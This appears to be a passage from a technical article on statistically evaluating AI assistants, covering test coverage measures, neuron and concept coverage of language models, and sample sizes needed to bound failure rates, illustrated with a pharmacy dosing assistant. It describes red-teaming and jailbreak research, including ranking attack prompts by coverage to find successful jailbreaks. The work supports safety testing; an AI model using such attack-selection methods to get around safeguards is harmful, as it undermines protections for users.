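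Coverage is also easier to agree on. After 20 passes on children's doses, raising p_e from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the remaining risk by about 100 but lowers the actual coverage of the dosing class only from 33% to 31%. This helps an auditor who sets one standard for many developers, because a developer can barely raise its coverage by claiming a low p_e.

Neither score protects against a wrong p_f. If a dosing fault would show in 0.2% of runs and the pharmacy assumes 2%, 100 passes appear to give the class 85% coverage when the correct figure is 17%. A reasonable compromise is to require a minimum coverage for each class with severe failures, then use estimated risk to allocate the remaining runs.

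### Testing by class or at random

Software engineers had already spent years on the related question of whether to take some tests from each class of input or to draw them at random from the use distribution. The first method, known as *partition testing*, guarantees some tests from every class, while random testing mostly tests common inputs.

In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos found that random testing did nearly as well as partition testing in simulations. Hamlet and Taylor reached a similar conclusion in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on how the failing inputs are spread across the partition's classes.

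To see how much the spread matters, suppose one class makes up 90% of use and another makes up 10%, and the tester can run ten tests. The overall failure rate is 1.09% in both rows of the table. The last three columns give the probability of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate in the common class | Failure rate in the rare class | Ten random tests | Five tests in each class | Nine common, one rare |
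|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Giving each class five tests quadruples the chance of finding a failure when failures are concentrated in the rare class. When they are concentrated in the common class, it cuts that chance by more than a third, because half of the tests go to the rare class, which has few failures. Dividing the tests in proportion to use, as in the last column, is never worse than random testing, but it gains very little. The large gain comes from knowing where the failures are, which is what p_e expresses.

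But the probability of seeing a failure is not always the right way to compare testing methods. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for defects so that developers can remove them, from *operational testing*, which samples ordinary use to find out how reliable the software already is. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) counts tests chosen to satisfy a coverage criterion as debug testing.

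Both teams compare the methods by the program's reliability at the end of testing. *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, an earlier paper by Frankl and colleagues, defined this *delivered reliability* as the program's reliability after developers have eliminated all the failures that the tests revealed. Debug testing can find many more faults than operational testing and still leave the program much less reliable, unless it tends to find the faults that matter most to users.

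For example, suppose one request in 10,000 is of a rare kind that fails half the time, and all other requests fail 1% of the time. Each kind has a single fault, which developers repair completely if a test reveals it. Five tests of each kind have a 97% chance of finding a failure, but they usually find only the fault in the rare kind, so they lower the expected failure rate only from 1.005% to 0.951%. Ten tests drawn at random from use have just a 10% chance of finding a failure, but they lower the expected rate to 0.909%.

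Delivered reliability counts every failure equally. If the unusual requests were about children's doses, and their failures were 1,000 times as bad as the others, the evenly divided suite would be better. Red-teaming, which concentrates on rare inputs whose failures would be severe, relies on this argument. But the number of failures a red team finds does not measure how much safer ordinary users are once those failures are fixed.

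### Categories, combinations and variety of prompts

Testers of AI systems use "coverage" for several measures. The simplest is the share of categories in a *harm taxonomy* that a suite tests, where the taxonomy is a list of the kinds of harmful request that a system should refuse. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of harmful prompts organised in this way. SorryBench has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic has thousands in 10.

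If a category counts as covered once it contains a prompt, the score is a form of potential coverage that weights every category equally. A suite with one prompt for each of SorryBench's 44 categories would score 100%. Suppose each category might contain a fault that shows in 10% of runs, and that such faults are unlikely. One passing run per category would then give actual coverage of only about 10%. Reaching 90% would take about 22 independent passing runs per category, or nearly 1,000 in total. If the faults showed in 2% of runs, it would take about 5,000.

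A taxonomy describes what the user asks for but not how they ask, and an assistant may fail only when several features of a request occur together. *Combinatorial coverage* measures the share of these combinations that a suite includes. Suppose the pharmacy varies the drug (ten options), the language (five), the way of stating the child's age (three) and the position of the age in the question (two). There are 300 possible combinations, but 50 well-chosen prompts can include every pair of options.

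Those 50 prompts would still miss many faults that occur only when three features are combined. There are 150 combinations of drug, language and way of stating the age, and 50 prompts can include at most 50 of them. Like a category score, a score of 100% for pairs shows only that the suite has tried each pair, perhaps only once. An assistant that fails on a particular pair in 2% of runs would probably pass.

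A suite can also cover every category with prompts that are nearly identical. *Input diversity* measures how much the prompts differ, often by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distances between the lists. Two film reviews that differ only in using "really" or "truly" would be very close together, so including both would add little.

Anyone can calculate these three measures, because they need no access to the system's internals. It is harder to establish whether higher scores lead to more failures found, because adding tests to a suite tends to raise both its coverage and the number of failures it finds. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary code, so *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), which studies tests written by language models, compares bug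 detection with suite size as well as with coverage. A fair test of a coverage measure would give two suites the same number of runs and count the failures each finds. The best evidence of this kind for language models concerns measures that require access to the model's internals.

### Coverage of a model's internal activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that each compute a number, the *activation*, from the numbers they receive. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the suite. It resembles the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Later versions divide each neuron's activation range into intervals and count how many the suite reaches, or count the neurons whose activation goes outside the range seen in training.

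In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven such measures on language models, the largest a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies by changing characters or words. The changes in one set made the model answer wrongly, as when "medicine" became "medicwne", while those in the other left its answer unchanged.

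Adding the failing inputs raised neuron coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more, on average, than adding the harmless ones, which suggests that neuron coverage is a poor sign of a suite's ability to reveal errors. In the models built like today's chatbots, failing inputs raised the share of neurons that exceeded their highest value in training by 22.6 points, and harmless ones raised it by 21.8, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Some measures also had little room to rise. With a threshold of 0.5, the original inputs had already activated 99.9% of the neurons in one model.

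The measures were better indicators of a suite's variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 real inputs with suites made mostly of slightly altered copies of a small subset. On classification tasks, the coverage scores were in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons. In another experiment, suites with a better balance of categories had higher coverage in 30 of 33 comparisons. These experiments compared coverage scores, not the numbers of failures found, so they support neuron coverage only as a measure of variety.

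Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for failures, and this time they counted the failures. They started from 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 altered versions by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided searches, they queued a version for further changes if it increased coverage without causing a failure.

| What guided the search | Failures in 10,000 inputs |
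|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neurons above a threshold | 1,604 |
| Neurons above their highest value in training | 1,801 |
| Neurons outside their range in training | 1,815 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

The search that used all three measures found 29% more failures than random changes did. The search that used only the simplest measure found just 15 more failures, a difference well within chance variation. Ren and colleagues attribute the 29% gain to many weak signals adding up, since the search keeps building on inputs that trigger something new in the model. However, they did not include a search guided only by differences between the texts, so a measure of variety that takes less compute might have worked equally well. The failures were also changed labels on tasks such as sorting news stories, and such failures may have little in common with dangerous answers.

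Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons are unrelated to safety, so counting all of them adds noise. They measure *concept coverage* instead. They give the model 100 harmful prompts, record the activations in its middle layers, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. They treat these directions as safety concepts, and their six scores measure how many of the concepts a suite activates, how strongly, and in what combinations.

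To compare this approach to neuron coverage, they added different kinds of prompts to a basic suite of harmful requests. The table shows the average increase in coverage across three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each.

| Prompts added | Concept coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Concept coverage, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
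| Rephrased copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. Harmless requests raised neuron coverage more than successful jailbreaks did, so choosing prompts to maximise neuron coverage could fill a safety suite with harmless requests. Concept coverage rose most when Wei and colleagues added jailbreaks. Among suites of 100 prompts, concept coverage was 52% higher for those with ten categories of harm than for those with two, while neuron coverage was only 1% higher.

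These results show that the scores behave as intended. In a more practical experiment, Wei and colleagues tested whether the scores could help a red team choose among existing attacks. They assembled a pool of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed, sorted the prompts into batches by category, and ranked the batches by how much each would add to coverage. When they took the top half of the batches, the concept-based rankings yielded between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average and reached 37 or 38 of the 44 categories, while neuron coverage yielded 89 and reached 33.

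Wei and colleagues do not report results for a random ranking, but it should score about 0.5 on their measure, the average share of successful attacks found as the selection proceeds. The concept-based rankings scored between 0.66 and 0.70, and neuron coverage scored 0.56. In a separate task, half of the prompts in the pool were invalid because they were rephrased copies or harmless instructions, so a random selection should be about 50% valid. Halfway through the SorryBench pool, 70% of the prompts selected using all six concept scores were valid, compared with 25% for neuron coverage, which did worse than random selection.

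This is the most direct evidence that a coverage score can help a red team find failures in a language model, but the harmful prompts that defined the concepts came from the same collections as the prompts being ranked. When Wei and colleagues tested suites on categories of harm left out of the defining set, concept coverage fell by 25%. A suite about a new kind of harm could therefore score low because nobody had included that harm when defining the concepts.

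An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), found that neuron activity differs between ordinary queries and jailbreaks. Its detector used these differences to distinguish the two with 93.61% accuracy. Activations therefore contain information about attacks, but a score that counts every newly activated neuron equally uses that information poorly.

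The largest model in Wei and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters, and both teams used models much weaker than those that companies now sell. Their measures also require access to activations, which outside testers of commercial models do not have. Such a tester could calculate concept coverage on an open-weight model and use it to choose prompts for the commercial one. The ranking experiments used the same model to measure activations and attack success, so they do not show whether this would work.

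## How many independent tests a claim needs

Remaining risk and actual coverage both depend on an estimate of how often each fault would show. An owner can avoid that estimate by making a claim about the whole system's failure rate, and can calculate in advance how many runs the claim needs. The number depends on the kind of claim. The pharmacy might state an upper bound, such as that its assistant fails on fewer than 1% of dosing questions. It might want only a shift of belief, becoming more confident that the assistant is acceptable. Or it might want to show a difference between two systems, such as that a new version fails half as often as the old one.

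These calculations assume that runs are independent and have the same failure rate. Real runs often share a prompt or template, which makes their results correlated, so a tester usually needs more runs than these formulas give.

### Upper bounds and the rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

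(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They took published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

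AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that red-teamers often use, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the exact bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, but this bound applies only to prompts from the same mix. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so applying a bound from either set to ordinary use would need further argument.

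If one of the 520 runs fails, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)^520 + 520 × p × (1 − p)^519 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.91%, so a single failure raises the bound by almost 60%. The same method, known as Clopper-Pearson, works for any number of failures.

| Failures | 95% upper bound after 520 runs | Runs needed to bound the rate at 1% |
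|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.91% | 473 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 628 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1,049 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number is 59. A failure raises the bound at any confidence level. In a table of 90% bounds in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), one failure in 500 trials raises the bound from 0.5% to 0.8%.

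An owner who requires zero failures will also reject many good systems. Suppose the pharmacy wants to show a failure rate below 1%, and the true rate is 0.1%. The assistant has only a 74% chance of passing all 299 runs. If the pharmacy instead plans 473 runs and allows one failure, it can make the same claim, and the chance of passing rises to 92%. It has to choose the plan before the first run, because extending a suite after a failure until the bound looks acceptable makes the stated confidence wrong.

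The Clopper–Pearson method also gives a lower bound, but it stays at zero until a run fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a major limitation when failures are rare, because getting a lower bound above zero can take an enormous number of samples. After 520 runs without a failure, a tester cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 runs.

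The upper bound is also not a best estimate, and treating it as one can make a risk look smaller than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives, so the rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that bound as the actual rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the paper's best estimate of the rate, 0.007%, gave a 5.3% chance.

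Winkler and colleagues prefer to report a full posterior distribution, but when a test finds no failures, that distribution depends heavily on the prior. In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical scans. Priors meant to express no knowledge gave 95% limits from almost zero to 1.8%, while a prior based on the old agent's known reaction rate gave 0.11%.

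### How often a bad system passes

The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the probability of a *false clean result*, in which a system with an unacceptable failure rate passes every run. The table uses Kaur's figures. The largest of the eight public suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

| Actual failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
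| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | below 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

For a system with an unacceptable failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing every run, the suite needs 299 runs if that rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. The same equation gives the number of runs without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below each of those levels. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 runs would pass a suite the size of AdvBench more often than not.

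### How far a clean result should shift belief

Instead of bounding the failure rate, Kaur compares two possible values of it: an elevated rate, p_u, and an acceptable rate, p_s. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test, as in Stoelinga and Timmer's model, where p_s is zero.

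Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the most commonly claimed improvement in safety reports. If p_u is 1% and p_s is 0.5%, 520 clean runs give a Λ of 0.073. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of the 1% rate at about 7%. If p_u is 0.1% and p_s is 0.05%, the same 520 clean runs give a Λ of 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

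The tester needs about −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) runs to reach a required ratio τ. At an elevated rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 runs, and dividing them by ten takes 458.

The formula can also be solved for the rate. If the owner can afford at most N runs, and r is the ratio p_s / p_u, a clean result can reach the required ratio only when the elevated rate is above

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

Kaur calls this failure rate a boundary because no clean result within the budget provides the required evidence about rarer failures. With 100,000 runs and a requirement only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one run in 72,000. Kaur suggests that some catastrophic harms may be rarer than that, in which case developers should stop enlarging the suite and look for other evidence. But the limit of 100,000 runs is Kaur's assumption, and the number a developer can afford depends on the cost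 of each run. A suite of that size costs $1,000 if each run is a short question that costs one cent to run and judge, but $500,000 if each is an agent task that costs $5.

### A clean result against a single failure

A single failure in n runs has a likelihood ratio of (1/r) × ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^(n − 1). With 520 runs and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure would multiply the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54. A clean result would divide them by 1.30, so the failure is stronger evidence.

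One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which Kaur calls the *crossing rate*. For 520 runs and r = 0.5, it is 0.13%. Below this rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, about 26 times as strong on a logarithmic scale when the elevated rate is 0.01%. Above it, Kaur finds that the clean result is stronger, by a factor of 1.4 when the elevated rate is 1%.

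That factor of 1.4 compares two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, so it gives an owner no reason to disregard a failure. In 520 runs, a tester would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so both a clean result and a single failure favour the lower rate. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favour the lower rate at twice the crossing rate, or 0.27% here. If the question is whether the system *can* produce a dangerous output, one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive, while a clean result is almost no evidence.

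### Red-teaming campaigns as trials

The likelihood ratio also works when the trial is a whole red-teaming campaign. Suppose a campaign would succeed against an unacceptable system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 runs without a failure to provide the same evidence, if an unacceptable system fails on 0.1% of runs and an acceptable one on 0.05%.

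If the campaign would succeed against an acceptable system 85% of the time, however, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a campaign informative, and the tester also needs to know how often it succeeds against acceptable systems. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate on a model known to have the harmful capability. Estimating it for acceptable systems is harder, and Kaur's figures are illustrative. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one after reading the previous answer, all 100 count as a single trial.

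### How far to rely on Kaur's analysis

The paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security vendor. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and a reader can check the sample sizes with a calculator. The failure rates are less certain, because Kaur takes them from sparse published estimates and applies the same ones to all eight suites, although one suite measures excessive refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Whether a particular suite is adequate therefore depends on rates that nobody has measured for it.

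Comparing only two rates is also a strong simplification. If the true failure rate were 1%, all 520 runs would pass about 0.5% of the time. If it were 0.5%, they would all pass about 7% of the time. A clean result therefore favours 0.5%, but it would be surprising at either rate and most naturally suggests that the true rate is lower than both. An owner who wants to know whether the rate is below 1% should use an upper bound, or a prior covering all possible rates. The likelihood ratio is more useful before testing, to check whether the planned suite could change anyone's mind.

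### What a wrong release costs

The required ratio τ should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that releasing an unacceptable system costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is the cheaper choice once the odds that the system is unacceptable are no higher than 1/L. Since the test multiplies the prior odds O by Λ, the clean result must satisfy

Λ ≤ τ = 1 / (L × O)

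Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. The threshold is 0.01, and meeting it takes 915 clean runs at an elevated failure rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad, the regulator would need only 457 more runs at the 1% rate. The size of the suite depends much more on how rare the failure is than on how bad a wrong release would be, since a failure rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many runs.

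The number of runs needed also depends on the prior odds. If the regulator began with a 10% probability that the system was unacceptable, 478 runs would be enough at the 1% rate. A developer who claimed that the probability was only 1% would need two runs. An auditor who accepts this rule should therefore ask for evidence for the prior odds as well as the test results.

### Detecting a difference between two systems

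Showing that one system is safer than another usually takes far more runs than bounding the failure rate of either. The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size. A standard approximation for the number of runs on each system is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per system, or 7,358 runs in total. If the tester also wants to detect a rise, the number increases to 4,670 prompts per system.

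With 520 prompts, the tester would expect about five failures from the old system and two or three from the new one. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. In Kaur's simulations, a suite of this size detected the improvement only 23% of the time, and the suite of 2,100 prompts detected it only 59% of the time. When the old system failed 8% of the time, half of the eight suites had adequate power. So a suite can be large enough to bound a failure rate of 1% but much too small to show that an update halved it.

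Giving both systems the same prompts may reduce the number of tests needed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) derives exact bounds from the prompts on which the two systems disagree, since the others do not favour either one. Suppose the old version fails 1% of prompts, and the new version fixes half of those failures and adds none. The systems then disagree on 0.5% of prompts. If neither version were better, five disagreements would all favour the new one only about 3% of the time, and about 1,340 prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least five. This is the best case. If failures are random from run to run, the systems will disagree in both directions, and using the same prompts will reduce the number of tests by almost nothing.

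The table compares the sizes for all three kinds of claim. In the belief and comparison rows, the alternative is half the rate at the top of the column.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below this level (95% confidence, no failures) | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate have halved (no failures) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold (no failures) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
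| The odds have fallen a hundredfold (no failures) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| A new system fails half as often (80% power, runs per system) | 3,679 | about 37,000 | about 371,000 |

### Why 384 attacks are not enough

Testers often take a sample size from opinion polling instead. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, used the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within a margin e:

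n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With p = 0.5, which gives the largest n, and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 384. Freenor and colleagues generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times to estimate the average success rate of an attack generator. A margin of 5 points is reasonable for a rate that could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

A margin of 5 percentage points is useless for a failure rate of 0.1%, because the margin is 50 times as large as the rate. With p = 0.001 and that margin, the formula gives a sample size of only two runs. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within half its value, a tester would need a margin of 0.05 percentage points and about 15,000 runs.

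The usual calculation of the margin after testing is also misleading when no run fails. The estimated p is zero, so the margin is zero as well, which would suggest that the system never fails. But a system that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all 384 runs 68% of the time. The exact upper bound on p after 384 clean runs is 0.78%.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates too low for any realistic amount of testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114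 years to appear.

A test that stops at the first failure would also be unreliable. Butler and Finelli calculated that if it wrongly rejected a good system 5% of the time, it would have a more than 50% chance of accepting one that failed ten times too often. Waiting for three failures would reduce that chance to about 2% but triple the expected length of the test. Fixing bugs as they appear does not make the task feasible either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed six bugs from a program. They estimated that reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

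They identified an exception for a system that receives one input a month but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each input. Testers could demonstrate the same reliability for that system in 16 days. Language models partly fit this description, because testers can run many copies in parallel and each question may correspond to hours of use by one customer. But a popular assistant answers so many questions that it needs a much lower failure rate per question. If an owner wants fewer than one dangerous answer a year from a system that answers 10 million questions in that time, the rule of three requires 30 million clean runs.

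Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. They showed that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one in two. Applied to runs instead of hours, the formula gives the pharmacy's system only about a 5% chance of answering the next 10,000 dosing questions without failure after it has answered 520 without one.

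A strong prior would allow a stronger claim, but then most of the confidence would come from the prior. In one of their examples, testing lasts 1,000 hours and the observer wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. The observer must essentially believe this before the test begins. A good record with earlier products does not justify such a belief. If n earlier products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 91% after nine successes. Combining this record with a clean test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

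According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

In their retrospective *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message was still valid. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted.

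For language models, the judge can limit a test suite well before the cost of runs does. If a judge misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 clean runs rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in a suite of 29,956 runs. However safe the assistant was, the pharmacy could not get a clean result from a suite that large unless someone checked every flagged answer.

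## Dividing the runs between new prompts and repeats

The sample sizes in the previous section are numbers of independent trials, and two suites with the same number of runs can contain very different numbers of independent trials. The pharmacy could use 500 runs to ask 500 different questions about children's doses, or to ask five questions 100 times each. With the second suite, it would learn a lot about those five questions but very little about any others.

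### What counts as one trial

What counts as a trial depends on the claim being tested. To identify the trial, a tester can ask what they would have to replace to repeat the evaluation from scratch. If the claim is about one exact prompt, they would run the same prompt again with new random sampling, so each run is a trial. If the claim is about dosing questions in general, they would write new questions, so each question is a trial.

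| Claim | One trial | Not additional trials |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt fails in fewer than 1% of runs | A run | Sentences within one answer |
| The assistant fails on fewer than 1% of dosing questions | A prompt | Repeats of the same prompt |
| The same, tested with questions generated from templates | A template | Variants of the same template |
| The agent rarely deletes files by mistake in office work | A task | Steps within a task, or reruns of it |
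| A skilled attacker rarely succeeds | A campaign | Prompts within the campaign |

Kaur counts a second campaign as a new trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

A published result can be impossible to interpret if it mixes these units. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, a public description of the model and its tests. Anthropic scored 1,640 responses, five to each of 328 prompts. It reported that four of the prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal.

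If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If it flagged a prompt whenever at least one of the five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would assume that each flagged prompt failed only once, but according to the card, one of them disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Reporting the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have removed the ambiguity without any extra runs.

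### How prompts and repeats affect the variance

Repeats of a prompt still carry some information about the wider claim. Suppose a tester draws M prompts at random, runs each one R times and averages the results. Each prompt has its own failure probability, p_i. The variance of the measured failure rate is

variance = V_b / M + V_w / (M × R)

V_b, the between-prompt variance, is the variance of p_i across prompts. V_w, the within-prompt variance, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) and measures how much results differ between runs of the same prompt. Repeats reduce only the V_w term, while new prompts reduce both terms.

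Suppose the pharmacy's assistant fails half the time on 4% of dosing questions and never fails on the others, so it fails in 2% of dosing runs overall. Then V_b is 0.0096 and V_w is 0.01. The table shows four ways to divide 500 runs between new prompts and repeats.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard deviation of the measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.63 percentage points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.08 |
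| 50 | 10 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.40 |

How much precision a suite loses by repeating questions depends on how the failures are spread across them. If every dosing question failed in 2% of runs, V_b would be zero and all four suites would be equally precise. Repeats would add no information if 2% of the questions always failed and the rest never did, because V_w would then be zero.

### The best number of repeats

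A tester who pays only for runs should therefore use each prompt once. But a good prompt can cost much more than a run, because somebody has to write it and work out what an acceptable answer would be. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_r the cost of running and judging it once. A budget B then pays for M = B / (c_p + R × c_r) prompts, and the variance becomes

variance = (c_p + R × c_r) × (V_b + V_w / R) / B

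Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One, R × c_r × V_b, grows as R increases, and the other, c_p × V_w / R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

R* = √((V_w / V_b) × (c_p / c_r))

If a pharmacist's time to write and check each dosing question costs $5 and each run costs five cents, R* is about 10. A budget of $1,000 would then pay for 181 questions asked ten times each, with a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points, or 198 questions asked once each, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Repeats are worthwhile here because ten runs add only 10% to the cost of writing and checking a question.

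### How many independent runs the repeats are worth

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results within a group are. For repeated runs of a prompt it equals V_b / (V_b + V_w), which is 0 if all prompts have the same failure probability and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. Survey statisticians use it to calculate the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. For groups of m runs, the design effect is

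1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. Anthropic did not report ρ for Claude 2, but if it was 0.5, the design effect for groups of five was 3, and the 1,640 runs were equivalent to about 547 independent runs. Sampling each prompt more often would not have helped much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed M / ρ, which is 656 for 328 prompts at that value of ρ.

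The same formula applies to prompts that share a template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, a suite's effective size is about 29% of its nominal size.

An effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact formula for an upper bound. Suppose the pharmacy runs 100 of its dosing questions five times each, with the 2% failure rate described above. The chance of a false clean result, in which all 500 runs pass, is 1.9%. Treating the runs as independent gives 0.004%. Using the effective sample size of 169 gives 3.3%, which is far closer but still only an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure probability and estimates how those probabilities are spread.

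### Measurements on a coding benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site that tests submitted programs automatically. They used 16 models and two versions of the instructions, and ran each problem five times for each combination of model and instructions, making 15,840 runs in total.

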